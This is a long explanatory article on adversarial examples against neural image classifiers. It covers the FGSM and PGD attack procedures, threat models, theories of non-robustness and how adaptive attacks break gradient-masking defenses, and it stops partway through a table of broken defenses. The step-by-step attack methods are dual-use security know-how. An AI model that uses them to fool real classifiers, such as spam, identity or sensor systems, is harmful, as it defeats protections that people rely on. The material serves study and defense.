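# Why neural networks are hard to defend against adversarial examples, and why their failures are hard to diagnose

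## What is an adversarial example, and how is one found?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually slightly, so that a machine learning model gets it wrong while a person would still judge it correctly. In the standard illustration, an image recognition model correctly labels a photograph of a panda, but labels it a gibbon after a change too faint for a person to see. Researchers have also made adversarial examples for speech, text, video and malware detection. These inputs are a security problem wherever somebody gains from a model's mistakes, as with spam filters, identity checks or military sensors. They are also a scientific puzzle, because the models that fail on them are otherwise accurate, and because most of the defenses proposed since 2013 have failed against determined attackers.

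### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. An image reaches the classifier as a list of numbers. Much of this research uses the collection Krizhevsky describes in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, which has 60,000 color images in ten classes, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is 32 pixels high and 32 wide, and every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so each image is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Each number is a brightness level from 0 to 255, which software usually divides by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs, and a network called AlexNet set off the boom in deep learning when it succeeded in the 2012 ImageNet contest. Many early experiments used MNIST, a set of small gray images of handwritten digits.

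A neural network for CIFAR-10 turns the 3,072 numbers in an image into ten scores, one per class, and assigns the label with the highest score. Each of the network's layers multiplies its incoming numbers by weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The weights are the network's parameters, written θ, and there can be billions of them. Training sets their values, without an engineer choosing each one.

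The loss, L(θ, x, y), is a single number that measures how badly a network with parameters θ does on an image x whose correct label is y. It is usually minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label, which is about 0.1 if that probability is 90% and 4.6 if it is 1%. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per parameter. Each entry is the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases. Backpropagation computes the whole list in one pass from the last layer back to the first. Training moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this over many images.

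An attacker holds θ fixed and adjusts the image to make the loss large, whereas training holds the images fixed and adjusts θ to make the loss small (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018, *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, MIT lecture notes). The attacker needs a gradient with one entry per input value instead of one per parameter, and the backward pass used in training can compute it too. Anyone who has a copy of a network trained by gradient descent therefore already has the main tool for attacking it.

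### How small is a small change?

Take a classifier f and an image x that f correctly labels y. An adversarial example is a second image x′ = x + δ for which

f(x′) ≠ y and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The list δ is the perturbation. The double bars stand for a norm, which is a measure of its size, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. All the images within distance ε of x form the ε-ball around x, and the attacker looks for a point in that ball with a wrong label. (The point must also be a valid image, with no brightness below 0 or above 255.)

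Most papers use one of two norms to measure the change δ. The ℓ∞ norm, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|, is the largest change to any single input value. A budget of ε = 8/255 in this norm, a common choice for CIFAR-10, lets the attacker change all 3,072 values by up to 8 brightness levels each. The ℓ2 norm, ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δᵢ²), is the straight-line distance between the original and changed inputs. An ℓ2 budget limits the total change and lets the attacker concentrate it on a few pixels.

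The choice of norm matters because two norms can rank the same two changes in opposite order. Moving all 3,072 values by 8 levels has an ℓ∞ size of 0.031 and an ℓ2 size of about 1.74. Switching a single value from 0 to 255 has a size of 1 in both norms. The single-value change is therefore smaller under ℓ2 but larger under ℓ∞, where it is some 32 times the usual budget.

Neither norm measures how similar two images look to a person. A slightly rotated photograph looks the same but lies far outside a small ε-ball around the original, because nearly every pixel value has changed. A large enough ball also includes images that look nothing like the original. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out that an attacker who may change each pixel value by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 can turn any image uniformly gray,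 which makes one earlier claim of 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7 hard to believe. The ε-ball is popular because it is precise and because, for small ε, nobody disputes that the correct label stays the same.

### Origins

*Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) traces the subject to 2004, when two groups got e-mails past linear spam filters by changing the text. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, two groups independently discovered the method that works on neural networks in 2013.

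Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) studied attacks on security systems in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*. The detectors they attacked give each file a score, positive for malicious and negative for legitimate. Their simulated attacker starts from a malicious file and takes small steps along the gradient that lower the score. If a step takes the file further from the original than an allowed distance, the attacker moves it back to the edge of the allowed region. They tested the attack on handwritten digits and on detectors of malware in PDF files, and found the detectors easy to evade. Unlike with images, removing content from a PDF file is not feasible, so the attacker can only add it.

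The other group came from image recognition. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They chose a wrong label and looked for the change with the smallest ℓ2 norm that produced it, whereas Biggio and colleagues had looked for the most damaging change within a fixed budget. They succeeded on every image they tried, for all the networks they studied. In their best-known figure, AlexNet labels a series of altered photographs "ostrich". The average distortion across 64 such images was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two brightness levels.

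Their search was slow because it solved a separate optimization problem for each image. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed that computing a single gradient is often enough to find an adversarial example.

### One step, and a worked example

Their attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), is one line:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)).

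Here ∇ₓ L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and "sign" replaces each of its entries with +1 or −1. The method computes the gradient once, at the original image, then moves every input value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss.

Using only the signs of the gradient's entries suits the ℓ∞ norm, which limits the change to each input value separately, so changing one pixel less doesn't allow a larger change to another. Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM to make the panda example for GoogLeNet, a network trained on ImageNet, with ε = 0.007, which corresponds to one brightness level. On MNIST, with a much larger ε of 0.25, the method made one network misclassify 89.4% of the test digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in those wrong answers.

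A linear classifier shows where the power of the method comes from. Suppose a classifier tells cats from dogs by multiplying each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by a weight and adding up the products. A positive total means "cat" and a negative one "dog". Let every weight be either +0.05 or −0.05, and let ε = 8/255, or about 0.031. A perturbation δ changes the score by Σ wᵢδᵢ. The attacker gets the largest change by matching signs: raise every value with a positive weight by ε, lower every value with a negative weight by ε (or do the reverse, to push the score down). Every term then pulls the same way, and the score moves by

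ε · Σ |wᵢ| = 0.0314 × 3,072 × 0.05 ≈ 4.8.

Now let chance pick the signs instead, with a coin toss for each value. The perturbation is exactly as large as before, 8 levels on every input, but about half the terms push the score up and half push it down, and they nearly cancel. The average change is zero, and the typical change (one standard deviation) is

ε · 0.05 · √3,072 ≈ 0.09.

The ratio is 3,072 divided by √3,072, or about 55, because terms with the same sign add up in proportion to their number, while terms with random signs typically add up only in proportion to the square root of their number. Suppose the classifier converts scores to probabilities with a logistic curve and starts out 92% sure of a cat, a score of 2.4. Typical noise leaves it at 91% or 92%. The attack lowers the score to −2.4, which makes the classifier 92% sure of a dog.

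The gap between the worst case and random noise widens with resolution. An image of 64 by 64 pixels has four times as many inputs as one of 32 by 32, and if the weights keep their size, the effect of the worst-case change grows fourfold while that of random noise only doubles. Researchers disagree about how far this arithmetic also explains the failures of deep networks, which are not linear. But random noise is a poor substitute for an attack on deep networks too. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to MNIST digits that a person could hardly read them, and a network still classified 51% correctly. Adversarial changes about one-sixteenth that size reduced accuracy to zero.

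### Many steps

For a linear classifier FGSM finds the worst point in the ball exactly. In a deep network the gradient changes from place to place, so a direction that raises the loss at the original image may no longer raise it a few brightness levels away, and one long step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack, takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

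xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) ).

The symbol α is the length of a step, and Π is the projection, the operation that returns a point to the ball if it has left it. In the version that Mądry and colleagues used, the attack runs as follows:

1. Start from a random point inside the ε-ball around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every input value by α in the direction that raises the loss.
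4. Set any value that is now more than ε from its original back to the limit.
5. Return to step 2, for a fixed number of rounds.

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues set ε to 8 brightness levels and α to 2, with 7 rounds for attacks during training and 20 for their hardest test. The procedure is close to what Biggio and colleagues had done in 2013, but Mądry and colleagues added evidence that it finds nearly the highest loss that a gradient-based attack can find. For each of five images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, they started the attack from 100,000 random points. The runs ended at many different points, but their final losses were almost the same, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They did not rule out isolated points with a far higher loss, which such a search could miss.

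That possibility affects how to read the numbers in this field. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly when an attacker may alter each image within a stated budget. Counting gives the first, but the second depends on how good the attack is. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist attack and measured a clean accuracy of 87.3%. Against FGSM it kept 56.1%, against 7 rounds of PGD 50.0%, and against 20 rounds 45.8%, all for the same network and the same budget. A robust accuracy that comes from running attacks is thus an upper limit, and a better attack can always lower it. (These are figures from 2017, and later networks do better.)

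### What the attacker wants and knows

A full threat model states what the attacker wants and knows, as well as the budget, which limits what the attacker may change. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack needs a particular one, such as "ostrich". In a targeted attack, the attacker lowers the loss for the desired label instead of raising it for the correct one. Targeted attacks are harder because only one label counts as success, whereas an untargeted attack on CIFAR-10 can succeed with any of nine wrong labels.

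FGSM and PGD are full-access ("white-box") attacks, meaning they need the network's weights, which they use to compute the gradient. Few real attackers have this access, but according to NIST the main reason to study such attacks is to test a system against the worst case. A query-only ("black-box") attacker can only submit inputs and see outputs. If the outputs include scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient from how the scores change across chosen inputs. If the outputs include only the final label, the attacker can still search for the points where the label changes. Both methods work, and NIST reports that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

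An attacker can also fool a model almost without querying it, by making adversarial examples on another model and using them against the target. Their success on the target is called transfer. Biggio and colleagues already had their less informed attacker collect similar data, train a substitute classifier and attack that. Szegedy and colleagues measured transfer between networks. Examples made for one small MNIST network caused a 20.3% error rate on another of a different size, and examples made for the second caused 6.6% on the first. Stronger random noise caused no errors. Transfer therefore works, but unevenly, and a full-access attack on the target itself does more damage. Seven rounds of PGD cut the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network to 50.0%. Its accuracy was 64.2% when the same attack used a separately trained copy, and 86.0%, nearly its clean accuracy, when the examples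 came from a copy with only ordinary training.

Attackers outside the laboratory may not use optimization to find adversarial examples. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of using optimization.

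All these attacks target a trained model when it is used, and everything that follows concerns only attacks of this kind. In data poisoning, the attacker instead tampers with the examples a model learns from, before or during training.

### Two meanings of "black box"

The term "black box" causes confusion because two communities use it differently. In security research, as above, a model is a black box to an attacker who sees only its outputs, though its owner may know thoroughly how it works. In debates about accountability and weapons, the term usually means that nobody, including the owner, can follow the model's reasoning. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study of military AI for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, is about this second problem, whether such systems are predictable and understandable.

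A better word for the second meaning is opacity. Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) distinguishes three kinds of opacity, which come from corporate or state secrecy, from a lack of technical training, and from machine learning itself and the scale at which it works. Disclosure addresses the first kind and education the second, but neither does much about the third, because even an expert who can see every weight in a network may be unable to tell why it produced an output. Szegedy and colleagues made the same observation in 2013, writing that the computation a network learns "can be difficult to interpret".

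Being able to see a model's weights is different from understanding how they produce its outputs. A spammer can't see inside a linear spam filter on a remote server, but the engineer who runs it can see its weights and understand its decisions. When a large image network's weights are published, anyone can inspect them, but no one understands how they produce the network's labels. This doesn't protect the network's owner, because an attacker can run PGD without understanding what the weights do. The attacker needs only the gradient of the loss with respect to each input value, which backpropagation computes even if no one can explain the network's labels before or after the attack.

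## Why do accurate networks have adversarial examples at all?

A network can label 19 of every 20 unaltered test images correctly and still fail on all of them under attack. Clean accuracy measures performance only on the test images themselves, but an attacker can choose any point in the ball around each image, including points that no camera would produce. Mistakes can therefore be too rare for random testing to find and still lie close to almost every image. Trained networks don't have to have this property, and researchers disagree about why they do.

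*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) gives four possible reasons why networks trained for these tasks aren't robust. There may be no robust classifier for the task. One may exist, but finding it may take more training data than anyone has, or more computation than is practical. Or researchers may not have found the right training method yet.

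### Linearity

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks have adversarial examples because they are too linear, whereas researchers had earlier guessed that they were too nonlinear. In a linear model, tiny changes to many inputs add up, as they did in the cat-and-dog classifier. Deep networks are not linear overall, but engineers build them from nearly linear parts because such parts are easier to train. For example, the function that replaces negative values with zero is a straight line on either side of zero.

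If a network behaves almost linearly throughout the ball, one long step should be enough to fool it. The success of FGSM, which takes one such step, supports this account, as does the failure of models with no depth. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a purely linear classifier, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of clean digits and 99% after FGSM with ε = 0.25. Linearity also explains why training on random noise, which barely moves a linear score, helps so little. A network they trained with random pixel changes still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples, compared with 89.4% after ordinary training.

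The linearity account works less well for attacks that take more than one step. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that some adversarial examples lie where a network is clearly not behaving linearly, and that less linear classifiers have not turned out to be more robust. The account also takes the weights as given, so it explains how a network adds up many tiny changes into a large one, but not why training settles on a function that is steep near the data. Goodfellow and colleagues themselves noted that a deep network, unlike a shallow linear one, can represent a function that stays flat around every training image and still separates the classes.

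### High-dimensional geometry

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied a problem simple enough to analyze exactly. Their data are points in 500 dimensions, each on one of two concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3, and the network has to classify which sphere a point is on. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 50 million points, and it made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. Then they ran PGD from points on the inner sphere, keeping every step on that sphere so that every point the attack reached was a valid input with a known label. The attack found mistakes at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting points, whereas the two closest of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart. When they repeated the training with fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found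 no mistakes.

The reason lies in the shape of high-dimensional spheres. Almost all of the surface is near the equator, and this holds for every choice of poles. Suppose a classifier's mistakes cover 1% of the inner sphere. They are farthest from everything else, on average, when they form one round cap around a pole. But in 500 dimensions a cap with 1% of the surface reaches nearly to the equator, where most points are. Gilmer and colleagues proved that for any classifier the average distance to the nearest mistake is at most about

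Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

where μ is the share of points misclassified, n is the number of dimensions, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With n = 500, the limit is 0.10 if the classifier gets 1% of points wrong and 0.21 if it gets one in a million wrong. Making mistakes 10,000 times rarer only doubles the distance. They trained 60 networks with up to eight hidden layers, and all of them came close to the limit.

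Even so, adversarial examples are avoidable on this dataset. Bubeck and colleagues observe that a robust classifier is trivial to write down, because it only has to measure a point's distance from the center. Gilmer and colleagues also found one by training a network that squares its internal values, with unlimited data. When they trained the same kind of network on only a million points, it still made no mistakes on 20 million test points, but most of the 500 coefficients that define its boundary were wrong. The errors cancel out for a typical point, but an attacker can move a point in a direction where the coefficient is wrong. When they started a network at a perfect solution and kept training it, adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps, because training lowers the average loss, which can fall while the worst case gets worse.

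On real images, test error explains less of the problem. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the data and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from the data. An ordinary network had an error rate of only 0.7%, but the average distance to its errors was 1.3, much smaller than its error rate required.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a limit that applies even to a classifier with no errors on clean data. They treat an image as a point in a cube with sides of length 1 and one dimension per input value. Let U be the highest density that a class reaches anywhere in the cube, where an even spread has density 1. Take any classifier that gives this class's label to less than half of the cube. Then a random image from the class is either misclassified or has an adversarial example within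 an ℓ2 distance of ε, with a probability of at least

1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε).

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) gives this corrected form. If the class is spread evenly, ε = 1 gives 99.3%. That budget is smaller than the usual 8-level change to a CIFAR-10 image, which has size 1.74.

Natural images, however, are far from evenly spread across the cube. Neighboring pixels resemble each other, so each class occupies a tiny part of the cube, which makes U enormous and the guarantee useless. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the size of these regions by fitting a box around each class in three image collections. For photographs of vegetable seeds at 32 by 32 pixels, the average box had a volume of about e^(−0.8n), with n = 3,072. With a correspondingly large U, the formula guarantees nothing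 until ε reaches about 28, which is half the length of the cube's diagonal and would ruin any picture. The estimate is rough because they had to add flipped, cropped and otherwise altered copies to each class, but the theorem would cover ordinary budgets only if the estimated exponent were hundreds of times too large.

Human vision is a second difficulty for any claim of inevitability. A theorem about every classifier also applies to people, who still recognize the panda. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) make this objection to a similar result in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, arguing that a limit that applies equally to people and networks doesn't explain the difference between them. People make mistakes, but their performance is good evidence that fairly robust classifiers of natural images exist.

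Shafahi and colleagues also doubt that high dimension itself causes adversarial examples. They enlarged MNIST images by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, and proved that the limit on robustness stays the same if the perturbation budget is scaled to match. Yet networks with ordinary training became much easier to fool on the enlarged digits, which the researchers attribute to weak training. They also compared CIFAR-10 with MNIST enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels, which has almost the same number of inputs. The CIFAR-10 networks were far more fragile, and they attribute this to CIFAR-10 images being more varied and less tightly clustered.

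Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues repeated the resolution test in 2026 by shrinking large photographs to four sizes between 64 and 400 pixels wide, so that the larger images contained real detail. They trained 192 networks, some with defenses. As resolution rose, fooling a network on 90% of images took a smaller average squared change per pixel. For one seed classifier built on the image model CLIP, the change needed fell tenfold. So the trend that the theorems predict is real, although their assumptions fail on the same images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from the data or from the design of the networks.

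Another geometric proposal is that the region a network assigns to each class fills nearly the whole space of possible images, so it is close to every image, including those of other classes. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, sampled these regions by starting from random noise and following the gradient until a CIFAR-10 network labeled the image with more than 90% confidence. The resulting images for one class varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while natural images of a class vary in roughly 10 to 20. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had regions of lower dimension, down to about 250. This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the method partly builds it in. If a fragile network becomes confident after a tiny change to the noise, the collected images are still nearly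 pure noise, which varies in every dimension.

### Features that people can't see

Ilyas and colleagues propose that adversarial perturbations contain real information about the class. Training rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not a person can see it, and some of these patterns are so faint that a small change to the input can reverse them.

An invented example with two measurements shows why a network would rely on such a pattern. The first measurement averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages +0.01 for cats and −0.01 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.005. The second is tiny but more reliable, so a classifier that uses it alone is right 97.7% of the time, compared with 84.1% for one that uses only the first. The best combination of the two is right 98.7% of the time, but it has to give the second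 measurement 400 times the weight of the first. An attacker who can shift each measurement by 0.02 can therefore make this classifier confidently label an average cat as a dog, almost entirely by changing the second measurement. The attack would barely affect a classifier that used only the first measurement, but that classifier would be wrong on about one clean input in six.

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labeled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

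E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

It is robust if it still agrees after the attacker has done the worst allowed damage:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

A non-robust feature is useful but fails the second test.

If adversarial perturbations consist of such features, a network should be able to learn from the perturbations alone. Ilyas and colleagues tested this in four steps:

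1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training image they picked a target class and ran PGD, within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, until the network saw that class. A picture of a dog, say, became a "cat" while still looking like a dog.
3. They relabeled the image with the target class. To a person, the new training set looks mislabeled.
4. They trained a new network from scratch on this set, and tested it on clean images with their true labels.

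They chose the target class at random in one version and based it on the true class in the other, so that every dog became a "cat", for example. They repeated the experiment on a part of ImageNet sorted into nine broad classes, with a larger perturbation budget of 3.

| Training set | CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | Nine-class ImageNet, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
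| Perturbed, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed-target result is lower than the random-target one, but it is stronger evidence. A network that had learned what dogs look like from the fixed-target training set would call every unaltered dog photograph a cat and score near zero. The new network can only have reached 43.7% by learning the faint patterns in the perturbations, and those patterns must also be present in unaltered photographs. Visible features could explain a little of the random-target score, because the perturbation can add a trace of those that match the new label. Ilyas and colleagues cite an analysis by Goh that found this gain to be small.

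They also ran the reverse experiment, rebuilding the training images to hold mainly the features used by a network already trained to resist attack. Ordinary training on one version of the rebuilt images gave 84.1% clean accuracy and 48.3% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.25, compared with 95.3% and 4.5% for ordinary training on the originals. The training method was the same in both cases, so fragility depends partly on the data.

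Non-robust features also explain transfer, because two networks trained on similar data tend to pick up the same faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-target set. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that learned most from that set.

The experiment proves that useful non-robust features exist and that networks can learn them, but not that every adversarial example uses them. Ilyas and colleagues report a counterexample by Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that don't transfer between networks and from which a new network learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and treats them as a separate kind. The experiment also doesn't identify the features. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*,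 look for the cause in the overlap between features that results when a layer stores more of them than it has dimensions.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether these non-robust features are useful in general. As *Natural Jammers* (2026) summarizes the objection, they are shortcuts that help only when a network learns from labeled examples. That would limit the claim without refuting it, since most classifiers under attack do learn from labels. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports finding such features outside the standard test collections. *Natural Jammers* adds that they can do harm even without an attacker. It identifies unaltered photographs on which attack-resistant networks do better than ordinary ones, and attributes the difference to non-robust features that mislead the ordinary networks.

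### Too little data

Even where a robust classifier exists, the training data may not be enough to find it. Schmidt and colleagues proved this for a simple case in which each example has d values and the two classes are bell-shaped clouds centered on θ and −θ. The entries of θ are about 1 in size, and the noise in each value is much larger, on the order of the fourth root of d. One training example is enough to learn a classifier with 99% clean accuracy, but learning one that resists an attacker who may change every value by up to ε requires on the order of ε²√d examples.

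The gap comes from the same arithmetic as in the linear account. The one-example classifier uses its training example as its weights. Each weight is mostly noise, but the noise nearly cancels when the classifier adds up d products for a new input, so the score is about d and has the right sign. An attacker who moves every input value by ε against the sign of its weight makes the noise add up instead. This lowers the score by about ε · d · d^(1/4), which exceeds d unless ε is below roughly d^(−1/4). Averaging n examples shrinks the noise by a factor of √n, so the attack lowers the score by less than d once n exceeds about ε²√d.

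Schmidt and colleagues proved that any learning algorithm needs nearly as many examples, however much computing power it has. With too few examples, every entry of the best available estimate of θ is so small that an attacker can subtract the estimate within the budget. No algorithm trained only on those examples can then distinguish the two classes.

However, the gap depends on the kind of data. If every value is either −1 or +1, a classifier can undo any change smaller than 1 by rounding each input to the nearer of the two, and one example is again enough. MNIST is close to this case because most of its pixels are nearly black or white. Adding a rounding layer greatly reduced the number of MNIST images that Schmidt and colleagues needed for robust training, but it made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

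CIFAR-10 shows signs of a data shortage. Schmidt and colleagues trained a network on it to resist attack, and the network did so almost perfectly on its training images. On test images, its clean accuracy was about 87% but its robust accuracy was only 47%, so robustness carried over much less well than clean accuracy. They also trained networks on a collection of more than 600,000 pictures of house numbers. As they added training images, clean accuracy leveled off well before robust accuracy did.

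Bubeck and colleagues doubt that data is the main obstacle. They proved that, for a broad range of tasks, if a robust classifier exists, a moderate number of examples is enough to find it, given unlimited computing time. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) proves that, in the worst case over all data distributions, robust learning needs at most a constant factor more examples than ordinary learning. Only weeks earlier, *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026) had described the best previous upper limit on the number of examples needed as exponential in the VC dimension, a standard measure of how varied a set of classifiers is.

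These theorems don't contradict Schmidt and colleagues. Linear classifiers with d inputs need on the order of d examples in the worst case, with or without an attacker, and √d is well below that. On Schmidt and colleagues' clouds, ordinary learning needs unusually few examples and robust learning needs more. Photographs may be similar, since networks learn to classify them accurately from far fewer examples than the worst case requires.

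### Too much computation

Bubeck and colleagues favor the remaining explanation, that finding a robust classifier takes too much computing time. They constructed a two-class task that a simple linear classifier can learn to perform accurately. A robust classifier also exists, and a moderate number of examples is enough to determine it, but no efficient algorithm from a very broad family can find it.

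These algorithms learn only from averages over the data, as gradient descent and most other standard methods do. The task's two classes are far apart along a few randomly chosen directions, but many of their averages match those of plain noise. To learn the robust pattern, such an algorithm needs a number of averages that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The data also contains a faint signal that reveals the label, which makes ordinary learning easy, but a small perturbation erases it. A follow-up, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018), constructs a task that is hard for every efficient algorithm to learn robustly if a standard assumption of cryptography holds. The robust classifier for that task tolerates changes about as large as the inputs themselves.

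The two constructions show that a robust classifier can exist, with ample data to identify it, and still be infeasible to find in practice. Both tasks are artificial, though, and neither paper shows that natural images hide their robust patterns in this way. Visible shapes do not behave like encrypted messages, and networks trained to resist attack do learn some of them.

### How the accounts fit together, and what they imply for defense

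Several of these explanations describe the same thing. In the two-measurement example, the classifier is linear, and it relies on a non-robust feature because doing so maximizes clean accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues regard the data shortage as a consequence of their account, because a network that must ignore non-robust features gets less information from each image and so needs more images. The faint signal in Bubeck and colleagues' artificial task is also a non-robust feature. The explanations do conflict on whether robust classifiers of natural images exist. Human vision suggests that they do, and the theorems to the contrary assume a spread of images that the 2026 measurements contradict.

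The accounts lead to different defenses. If linearity were the whole cause, more strongly curved networks would help, but so far they haven't. If rare mistakes were the cause, as on the spheres, ordinary improvements in accuracy would eventually make networks robust, but very slowly. Shafahi and colleagues note that a classifier could escape their limits by answering "don't know" over most of the cube, though an attacker could still force it to give that answer. If the features account is right, a defender has to change what training rewards, and should expect to lose some clean accuracy where the faint patterns carry information that nothing else does. If the cause is too little data, more images will help. Size may matter too, because a network can be large enough to be accurate but too small to be robust. On spheres in 2,000 dimensions, Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with half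 the units it needed for a perfect solution, and its estimated error rate was still below one in 100 million.

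## Why do defenses that look strong keep getting broken?

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) observe in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an attacker only has to demonstrate one way past a defense, while a defender must show that no attack can succeed. Attackers are usually allowed to change each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by up to 8 brightness levels in either direction, which gives each value up to 17 possible settings. A single image therefore has up to 17^3,072 allowed versions, a number with 3,780 digits, and a robust classifier has to label all of them correctly.

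The attacker also moves second. Once a defender has settled on a model, the attacker can study it and design an attack specifically for it, called an adaptive attack. Cryptographers face the same kind of opponent but can show, under reasonable assumptions, that nobody without the key can read a message. Goodfellow and Papernot explain in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* why neural networks lack a comparable theory. Finding an adversarial example means solving an optimization problem so irregular that mathematicians have no good tools for describing its solutions. Apart from a few methods that come with proofs, defenders have therefore had to run attacks on their own models and report that those attacks failed.

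### Hiding the gradient

Many failed defenses stopped an attack without removing the weakness it exploited. Goodfellow and Papernot illustrate this with a model that normally reports probabilities, such as 99.9% airplane and 0.1% cat. An attacker can use the gradient to find which tiny changes make "cat" more likely. Suppose the owner has the model report only its top label. After a tiny change the output is still "airplane", so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But the model still misclassifies every image it misclassified before, and the attacker has only lost the easiest way of finding those images.

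An attacker can also exploit transfer by training a substitute model on the labels that the original returns. The substitute has an ordinary gradient, and many adversarial examples made on it also fool the original. An attacker with full access doesn't need a substitute, because the probabilities are still there inside the model. Hiding or scrambling the gradient, as this defense does, is called gradient masking.

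Masking can happen by accident. Goodfellow and Papernot report it for networks trained on adversarial examples from fast one-step attacks, and for defensive distillation, which trains a second network to reproduce the first one's probabilities so that its outputs vary more smoothly. In both cases, adversarial examples made on another model often succeeded where a direct attack failed.

Researchers still propose defenses of this type. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) examines a leading defense against attackers who can only query a model and see its scores. That defense leaves the label alone but distorts the scores, so changes that bring the attacker closer to success often appear to do the opposite. On ImageNet, models with this defense kept 61.7% accuracy under ordinary query attacks, but only 41.5% when the attacker reversed the direction of the search each time it stalled.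 Fu and colleagues propose a replacement that distorts the scores less predictably, and it withstood the adaptive attacks they tried. It may well raise the number of queries an attacker needs, but it also leaves every label unchanged, so all the adversarial examples remain. They acknowledge that it makes no difference to attackers who use only the labels.

### Nine defenses, then thirteen more

To measure how common gradient masking was, Athalye and colleagues examined the nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, whose developers claimed robustness against full-access attackers without proof. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients. The researchers broke six of these completely and one partly, under each paper's own threat model.

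They found three sources of masking. Some defenses contain a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding. Some add randomness, so a gradient computed on one run is a poor guide to the next. Others pass the image through such a long chain of computations that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes enormous. Attackers have a general way around each of these. They can compute the gradient through a smooth approximation of the step, average it over many random runs, or restate the problem to remove the long chain.

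| Defense | What it does to the image | Robust accuracy its developers reported | After an adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each brightness value into a row of ones and zeros | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations | Removes parts of the image and rebuilds them | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes its size and position at random | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves it toward what a generative model considers typical | 46% | 9% |

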